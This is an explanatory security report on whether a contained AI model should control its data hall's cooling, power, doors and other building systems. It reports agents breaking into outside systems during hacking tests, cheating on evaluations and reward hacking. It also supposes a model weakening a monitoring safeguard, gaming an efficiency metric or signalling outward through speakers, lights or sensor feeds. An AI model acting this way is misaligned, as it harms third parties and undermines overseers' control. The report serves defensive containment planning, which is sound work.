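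OpenAI ran its models with reduced protections in the July tests. When it later added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in public use, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. A contained model in training is often closer to the conditions of the July tests, so its developer should not assume that it would behave as well as the public version.

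In August, AISI's *Incident Report* also disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity test. AISI had given its agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

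Milder misconduct is more common. According to The Decoder, AISI found that models cheated unprompted in 7.8 to 14.1% of runs in its cyber evaluations. AISI does not treat every instance as deceptive, and it found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so developers cannot count on the problem disappearing as models improve. In simulations AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra attacked software that others rely on, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

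None of these cases involved a building, but they suggest how a model could come to misuse one without having any goal of escaping or harming people. Processors slow down when they get too hot, so a model in Hall One aiming for a higher score on a timed task might try to get colder air for its own racks. If this took cooling away from the cupboard that houses the monitoring computer, the model would have weakened a safeguard just to finish its work sooner.

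### Harm without a bad aim

A model can also damage equipment by misreading data. If a technician moved a temperature sensor from the front of a rack to a spot beside an air outlet, and nobody updated its label, the readings would make the rack look cool. A model that trusted them could reduce the cooling until the servers shut down. A narrow controller could make the same mistake, so Hall One should have a second sensor whichever system runs the cooling.

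General-purpose models may also respond differently to the same readings on different occasions. A model that chose a setpoint every five minutes would make 2,016 decisions a week, about two of them bad even if the error rate were only one in a thousand. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens in a working data hall, since the 2026 review of language models in heating and cooling found no study of sustained operation.

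A badly specified goal can cause trouble even if the model reads every sensor correctly. OpenAI's account of the July incident recalls a well-known agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned points by collecting the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) would be a similarly poor goal for a model in Hall One because the model, unlike a controller that only adjusts valves, could improve this ratio of total to computing energy by making the computers use more energy. Suppose the racks are half idle and draw 0.58 megawatts, while cooling and other overheads take 0.4. The PUE is about 1.69. If the model filled the racks with pointless calculations, the computers would draw 1.16 megawatts and the overheads perhaps 0.6. The PUE would fall to about 1.52, but the hall would use 80% more electricity.

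A model's errors are sometimes hard to separate from its dispositions. OpenAI found that many agents in the July incident already had the answer they needed but had misunderstood the grading. They kept attacking outside systems for days without improving their scores. To prevent a repeat, a developer would have to correct both the misunderstanding and the agents' willingness to break into other people's systems because of it.

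### The sceptical case

No model is publicly known to have misused the building that houses it. The only well-known test that comes close used a fictional scenario from which researchers had removed every decent option, and the company that ran the test called it contrived. Models usually do a job honestly when they have a way to, and running a cooling system is an ordinary job with plenty of honest ways to do it well.

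The real incidents of 2026 also had a narrow cause. Models under reduced safeguards were trying to pass very hard hacking tests and broke into computers where they thought they would find the answers. That motive would not give a model a reason to tamper with a chiller. Hall One's developer could avoid giving such tests to the model that runs the cooling and could use the same safeguards as a public product, which have already shown a large effect. It could also monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

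Sceptics can also point out that developers already trust people with this equipment. The cooling contractor could wreck the chillers, and staff in Aurora accidentally disabled a data centre's cooling. If a developer accepts those risks, it seems inconsistent to reject a model that works within fixed limits, never gets tired and leaves a record of every command. Money spent on defending the building from the developer's own model might prevent more harm if it were spent on guarding against theft or securing the contractor's login.

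### The precautionary case

A developer that isolated a model because it was unsure how the model would behave cannot then connect it to the chillers on the assumption that it will behave well. The developer has more reason to trust a contractor, because people have long experience with contractors, can check their references and can prosecute any who deliberately cause damage.

The lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any models have had the chance to misuse a building. If ten contained models had each run their own halls for a year without incident, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 26% per hall per year, and no public record shows even ten models doing so. Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no real case of agentic misalignment, but a year later several organisations had reported agents taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. None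 of these cases repeated the server-room scenario.

Good behaviour in tests does not show that a model would refrain from misusing facility access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it against signs that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

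A model that runs for long enough is likely to encounter rare circumstances. Choosing a setpoint every five minutes means making about 105,000 decisions a year. If each decision had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of presenting the model with a strong reason to misbehave, the probability of at least one such case in a year would be about 65%. The model might still behave well, but the developer would be relying on its disposition in the situations where there is the least evidence of how it behaves.

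Monitoring also depends on what it covers and how people respond to it, and halt systems help only after someone has recognised a problem. OpenAI had effective monitors, but they were not running on the tests in question. One of its teams noticed early signs in late May, weeks before the breach, but the leaders who later handled the security problem did not know how serious those signs were.

The sceptics are right that this evidence does not support a high probability of deliberate misuse, and a developer would be wrong to quote the 96% figure as a forecast for Hall One. But the case for precaution does not depend on a high probability, because nobody has measured how much more a contained model would save than a narrow controller. The comparison with contractors would be stronger if the cooling would go unattended without the model.

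### Evidence that would change the balance

A confirmed case of a model using building equipment against its operators' wishes would be the strongest evidence against the sceptical view. A controlled test could also be strong evidence if it avoided the main fault of the server-room scenario. Researchers could give a model an ordinary cooling job, a realistic goal and several honest ways to achieve it, along with access to a door or a monitoring computer that the job did not require. If the model used that access without any prompting, a lack of better options could not explain the result.

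The same test could support the sceptics. If current models left the unnecessary equipment alone in 3,000 independent runs, researchers could be fairly confident that the rate of misuse under those conditions was below 0.1%. The result would be more convincing if separate teams repeated it with different models, made the task frustrating or impossible in some runs, and found no sign that the models knew they were in a test. It would also help to repeat the server-room scenario with current models and give them an honest alternative, since the original cannot show how much the lack of one mattered.

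If models reliably completed a successor to Cooling Tower that included live defenders, sceptics could no longer rely on good network security to stop a model that misbehaved. If models failed, a developer might reasonably worry less that a model with no connection to the building would break in, but the failure would be much less reassuring about a model that already had an account on the BMS.

Evidence about a model's mistakes is the easiest to collect, because it requires only a long trial with independent sensors and a fallback. A good result would show that the model can run the cooling competently, but it would be poor evidence about whether the model would misuse its access.

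## Which connections to refuse, limit or allow

A developer can settle most proposals to connect a contained model to its building with four questions:

1. Does the connection open a path to the outside, or widen an existing one?
2. Does it touch a safeguard, or anything that a safeguard needs?
3. Does it let the model contact people or learn about them?
4. Could a narrow controller do the job instead?

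A path to the outside is sometimes tolerable, because the developer can limit how much it carries. Access to a safeguard is more serious, because one short command may be enough to disable it. The fourth question, whether simpler equipment can do the same job, is often decisive. If it can, the developer has little to gain by taking even a small risk.

### Verdicts for Hall One

The verdicts below are judgements, not requirements of any standard. They assume that the developer isolated the model because they do not fully trust it. "Refuse" means that the contained model can neither read from the equipment nor command it.

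| Connection | Path outside? | Safeguard? | People? | Narrow controller instead? | Verdict and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack temperatures, read-only | None, if the link is one-way | No | Slight clues to who is present | Yes, for most uses | Allow coarse readings through a one-way export, if the model needs them |
| Forecast of computing load, sent to the cooling | Cooling records | No | No | The job scheduler can send it | Limit to a few levels at fixed times |
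| Cooling setpoints | BMS records and the contractor's login | Yes, monitoring computers need cooling | Very little | Yes | Refuse; use a narrow controller and hard-wired limits |
| Power distribution | Power records and remote management | Yes, staff need it to stop the racks | No | Yes | Refuse; give staff breakers they can open by hand |
| Backup power | Often, through remote management | Yes, cameras and monitoring need it | No | Yes, an automatic transfer switch | Refuse; give the monitoring its own supply |
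| Fire suppression | Often, an alarm line to the fire service | Yes | Yes, an alarm empties the hall | Yes, the fire panel | Refuse; keep the panel separate from the BMS |
| Doors | The access-control server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse; give staff a mechanical key |
| Cameras | Often, through remote viewing | Yes | Yes | Yes, an ordinary recorder | Refuse; record on a separate network |
| Occupancy sensors | The BMS | Yes, if they trigger the intrusion alarm | Yes | Yes, a wired switch | Refuse; remove any that the alarm does not need |
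| Speakers | Sound can leave the room | Yes, for evacuation | Yes, directly | Yes, recorded messages | Refuse; connect them only to the fire panel |
| Lighting | Light can reach windows and cameras | Yes, cameras and staff need it | It could signal to staff | Yes, a timer or wall switch | Refuse; use switches with no network connection |
| Contractor's remote login | Yes | Yes, it can change limits | Yes, the contractor | No, but a visit can replace it | Remove, or limit to supervised sessions |

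The developer would lose little by refusing most of these connections, because ordinary equipment already performs the same functions. A transfer switch starts the generators without help from an AI, and a fire panel releases the fire-suppression gas. The job scheduler can balance the electrical load between rows of racks by moving work from one row to another, without operating a breaker.

Letting the AI control the lighting would save little money, though it looks harmless. If the hall's lights draw 3 kilowatts, leaving them on all year costs about $2,600 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and a motion switch wired directly to the lights would save most of that without involving the AI.

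A developer worried only about theft could relax some of these restrictions. It would still have to refuse any two-way link between the model's network and the BMS, because a thief could use that link too.

### Cooling control

Refusing to let the model control cooling is the hardest refusal to defend, because cooling is the only job in the table where better control saves a lot of money. Suppose a developer's site has no outside connections, the monitoring computer has its own air conditioner, the model can choose between only two temperatures, and a separate cut-out protects the racks. The answers to the first three questions would then be close to "no", and connecting the model would be much less risky than in Hall One.

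But a narrow controller could choose between two temperatures just as well, so the developer would be maintaining all these precautions for no known gain. If a trial showed that the model saved far more energy than a good narrow controller with a forecast of the workload, the verdict could reasonably change from "refuse" to "limit" at a site like this one, though not in Hall One.

The forecast should come from the job scheduler. A scheduler that reported the expected load each hour as low, medium or high would send at most 38 bits a day, compared with about 900 for a model that chose among nine setpoints every five minutes. A model that controls its own workload could still influence the forecast, so the developer should treat it as a small outgoing channel.

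The contained model could also suggest better cooling strategies without a live connection. Engineers could give it old cooling records and implement any strategies that they understood and could test. This would take more of their time than installing the model's code, but they would review each strategy once, whereas a model in charge of the setpoints makes 288 decisions a day.

A narrow controller has its own drawbacks. The developer has to buy it, adapt it to the building and pay someone to maintain it. The supplier may expect a cloud connection, in which case staff would have to carry updates in by hand. The controller also doesn't hide the computing load.

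### Read-only temperature data

One-way exports usually use a data diode, which has only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no software fault or changed setting can reverse the flow of data. *Securing data centers in the agentic AI era*, a blog post from the security company Tenable, calls physical air gaps protected by such hardware a gold standard for high-security sites.

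The diode has to point towards the model. A diode pointing out of the hall would keep intruders from sending anything in, but it would let the model send data out.

Where the data is stored matters too. Integrity360's *New OT connectivity guidance*, a security company's summary of official advice, describes copying a control network's database of past readings into a buffer network through a one-way transfer. The one-way transfer protects the chillers, but if the contained model and the cooling contractor could both log in to the buffer network, the model might be able to leave something there for the contractor to find. In Hall One, the copy should be inside the model's own network, where the contractor cannot reach it.

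A one-way link still carries information inwards, and an outsider who broke into the BMS could use false readings to send the model a message. Forty sensors that each report once a minute, to a tenth of a degree over a range of 20 degrees, could carry about 440,000 bits a day, or roughly 18 pages of text. Sending only an hourly average for the hall, rounded to the nearest degree, would reduce that to about 100 bits a day.

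The developer should also check where the readings come from. Guo and Tomlinson describe the small management processors on server motherboards, which report temperature, power draw and fan speed. The same processors can install firmware and control how a server starts up. An account that seemed to offer only temperatures could therefore give the model power over the computers that contain it. Separate thermometers avoid this problem, and so does an export that copies only the numbers.

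Companies already commonly seek to share building data across networks. The Open Compute Project's *Data Center Facility* describes an industry group's work on secure ways for data-centre operators to share cooling and power data with tenants. The group excludes data from life-safety systems, and Hall One's developer should exclude it too.

Someone should write down why the model needs even this feed before allowing it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises owners to prepare a business case for every connection to operational technology, covering its benefits, the possible effects of a compromise, any new dependencies, and the senior person responsible for the risk. If the only reason is that the data might be interesting, the developer can refuse the feed and avoid buying a diode. A diode also makes faults harder to notice, because the receiver cannot send a request for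 a missing reading.

### Cameras and motion sensors

Some devices that detect people protect the hall, so the developer cannot remove them all. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires motion detection inside hardened rooms and sensors at every entrance. Where staff leave protected material in the open, they must respond to an alarm within five minutes. Hall One can keep its motion sensors if they report to an intrusion alarm panel separate from the BMS.

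A camera inside the hall would show what people did at the racks, which investigators might need to know. But it could also record indicator lights and screens, and anyone who hacked it could see the most sensitive room in the building. Thiergart and colleagues do not permit cameras or microphones in hardened rooms. The rule is one of their controls on conferencing equipment, so they may not have had security cameras in mind, but the wording covers them.

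Hall One's developer could put cameras outside the entrance, facing the doors, and rely on people inside. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people in a hardened room at all times, and one of them could notice if the other did something odd. This takes a lot of staff time, and if the two act together, the only account of what happened inside would be theirs.

### The contractor's login

The simplest remedy is to end remote access and have the contractor visit. If that meant 20 extra visits a year at $1,000 each, it would cost $20,000 a year, and a chiller could stay out of service for longer while somebody drove to the site. A developer with two chillers and one technician on call might decide that the delay is the bigger problem.

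NCSC recommends limiting connections. Owners should switch them on only when somebody needs them, and an outside engineer should log in to an intermediary computer that records commands and passes them on. In Hall One, a staff member could plug in the cable when a chiller failed, watch the session and unplug the cable afterwards.

Supervision would make a stolen password much less useful, but a skilled intruder might still hide something in an ordinary repair. The contractor would also see cooling records that reveal the computing load. Fault codes and a short extract of recent readings are usually enough to diagnose a chiller, so the developer can withhold the rest. If the model's network has any link to the BMS other than an inward diode, the developer should remove the contractor's login, because even a supervised session would connect the model to the internet while it was open.

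### Hard-wired limits

A hard-wired limit acts through its own switch and wires, so nobody can change it over a network. In Hall One, thermostats could cut power to the racks when the air there became too hot, whatever the narrow controller or the BMS was doing.

The existing air-handler controllers are a poor place for such a limit. Some may be too old to receive security updates, and the NCSC advises against using products that don't receive updates to implement security controls.

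Buying the thermostats from a different manufacturer would make a single flaw less likely to disable both the controller and the limit. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to the encryption devices that connect sites, requiring two in a row from different suppliers. They also repeat a warning from NIST's catalogue of security controls that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. A simple thermostat would add less complexity than a second computer.

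Hard-wired limits sometimes stop equipment unnecessarily. If the developer saves a training run every half hour and a restart takes an hour, each unnecessary stop loses up to an hour and a half of computing. Technicians have to test the switches and adjust them by hand when the hall gets new racks. The limits also don't prevent changes within the permitted range.

### Manual fallback

People need to be able to run the hall if the narrow controller fails or investigators want it switched off. NCSC tells owners to ask whether they can continue operations by hand if a connection fails, and whether they have tested the procedure. Alston & Bird's *Secure Connectivity for Operational Technology*, a law firm's summary of the same guidance, adds that owners should confirm they can isolate particular sites and services.

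Hall One could overheat within minutes, so a fallback that starts with a phone call would be too slow. The air handlers should return to fixed settings automatically, which gives staff time to reach the equipment and take over. Twice a year, staff could practise this by disconnecting the building management system for an afternoon and running the cooling from the plant room.

The drills use staff time, and fixed settings waste some energy because they have to suit the hottest day and the heaviest load. The largest cost is round-the-clock staffing. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time jobs once holidays and sickness are included. Hall One already has a staffed control room, but a site designed to run without people would have to add these jobs. Manual operation also offers little protection against a problem that nobody has noticed.

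### An independent power cut

The breaker handles in the corridor matter more in a hall built to the SL5 draft, because the two-person rule would bar a technician working alone at night from entering the room.

The two-person rule should not apply to the handles that cut the power. In its catalogue, NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring two people's approval when safety calls for an immediate response. One person should be able to cut the power, while restoring it could require two, which would make a hasty restart difficult but still let staff correct a false alarm easily.

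Staff may still hesitate to stop the hall because lost computing time costs money, which the Foundation for American Innovation says complicates decisions about containing an incident. If Hall One held 800 accelerators that each rented for $3 an hour, an hour's stop would cost $2,400, a small price for checking a serious alarm. Managers should tell staff in advance that nobody will blame them for a mistaken stop. On a site a hundred times larger, the same hour would cost $240,000, so the developer would need to settle the rules for stopping before an emergency.

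A careless or angry employee could misuse a power cutoff handle in a corridor, so the handle needs a cover and an alarm. Cutting the power also erases the computers' memory, which investigators might want. A software halt is therefore the better first step if staff have time to try it and can confirm that it worked.

### Removing equipment nobody needs

Removal is often the cheapest remedy, and it works even if the model is more capable than anyone realised, because the model can't send a message through a speaker that has been removed. In Hall One, the developer could replace the ceiling speakers with sirens and flashing lights if the fire code allows it. It could also take out unused occupancy sensors and the wireless parts of controllers. Thiergart and colleagues require all equipment in hardened rooms to be hardwired, with any wireless capability physically removed or disabled. Removal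 is safer for Hall One because a technician could switch a disabled radio back on.

The developer loses some convenience by refusing connections. A manufacturer may refuse to honour the warranty on a chiller controller if its modem is removed, and staff will have to walk to equipment they used to check on a phone. The fire code may also require spoken announcements, in which case the speakers have to stay.

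Unwanted equipment tends to reappear. Tenable warns that devices managed through the cloud can accidentally bridge networks that people believe are isolated. The NCSC notes that an unsecured radio link inside a control network may not appear on the network diagram. A technician should inspect each replacement part for radios and spare network ports before it enters the hall, and check the installed equipment against the diagram from time to time.

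### What the draft standards require

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, covers measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but add that contributing does not imply endorsing the whole document.

The draft would rule out a cable from Hall One's model to its BMS. It prohibits external network connections and requires any system with network access to protected information to be inside a hardened room. To install the cable, a developer would have to move the BMS server and everything on its network into hardened rooms, and end the contractor's login. Lampson's rule for confined programs leads to much the same result.

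A one-way temperature feed might be acceptable, but the readings would count as external data. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold such data in a separate area and screen it for content designed to manipulate a model. They acknowledge that nobody can yet screen data reliably against a sophisticated attacker. Temperature readings are much easier to check than a maintenance manual, because developers can confirm that a file contains only 24 whole numbers between 15 and 35.

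Computers with direct access to the weights go into stricter sections, where hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. The draft sets no figure for the cap. At 25,000 bits per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about ten years. That rate still allows about a page of text per second, so the cap would not protect short secrets.

The draft's brief rules for the building itself require an intact perimeter and equipment on the power supply that prevents outsiders from learning anything from the lines. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several hardened rooms share. This would matter in Hall One if a second contained model ran next door on the same chillers. Separate air handlers and records would limit what each model could learn about the other. Two complete cooling plants would limit this further, but the halls could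 then no longer share a spare chiller.

The draft's bigger gap is its lack of measures specific to misaligned models. Defences against state attackers also help here, but vetting staff does not restrain a model, and encrypting the traffic between chips does not keep the model away from the speakers. Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to address this threat more directly. Until then, a developer could follow every rule in the draft and still have to decide for itself which equipment the model may operate.

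NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing side, so it does not fill the gap. They count autonomous AI agents as insiders and recommend a technical mechanism that requires a person's final approval for critical actions. Their example is putting an unapproved model into service, but opening a breaker would be a critical action too. They also list malicious use of power and heat among the risks when several customers share a data centre, but they do not explain how to prevent it. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September.

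Other parts of NIST may provide guidance on building systems. NIST has a project on cybersecurity for these systems and said it would publish a draft revision of its general OT guide later in 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update*, the revision may cover building automation in more detail.

The Foundation for American Innovation's February 2026 gap analysis helps explain why developers have so little guidance. It compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The standards work well in the settings they were designed for, which did not include AI training. Developers either treat these sites like ordinary data centres or invent their own rules. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an established standard, an approach the SL5 draft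 took a month later.

The foundation also found that, except at classified sites, common standards rarely call for enough protection against leaks through radio waves and other emissions. The foundation's main concern is theft and sabotage by states and human insiders. The guidance from CISA and its partners covers AI that operates equipment, but mostly addresses mistakes and outside attackers. A developer therefore has to combine these documents and add its own rules for a model it does not trust.

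### Human error and wasted energy

Human operators make mistakes too, as the cooling failure in Aurora showed, and a hall run by hand will probably waste energy. These are good reasons to automate, but a narrow controller addresses most of them, and hard-wired limits protect the racks from both its errors and the staff's.

The Aurora failure began when people did not follow a maintenance procedure, so better setpoints might not have prevented it. A separate model outside the isolation boundary could read maintenance records and warn staff about a missed step. It would need no access to the valves, and if a warning was wrong, staff would lose only the time spent checking it.

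Human operators also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas copies of one model in twenty halls might all respond badly to the same unusual sensor reading. A narrow controller has this weakness too, which is one reason to keep the limits separate from the controller.

The energy savings lost depend on what the developer refuses. If it refuses all automated optimisation, Hall One would forgo savings of roughly 600 to 900 MWh a year, about 4 to 6% of its electricity. If it refuses only the contained model and uses a narrow controller instead, it loses only what the model would have saved beyond the controller. If the model could cut cooling energy by five percentage points more, that loss would be about 210 MWh a year, or 1.4% of the hall's electricity, worth $21,000.

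That is a small cost for one hall, but a company with a hundred such halls would pay $2.1 million a year, and the extra electricity would also cause environmental harm. The developer can test whether the difference is real without connecting the contained model. Engineers could give the model recorded data from past days, ask it to choose setpoints, and compare its choices with the narrow controller's in a simulation of the hall. The simulation would not establish how much either would save in practice, but if the contained model did no better in it, the developer would have no energy-saving reason to connect it.
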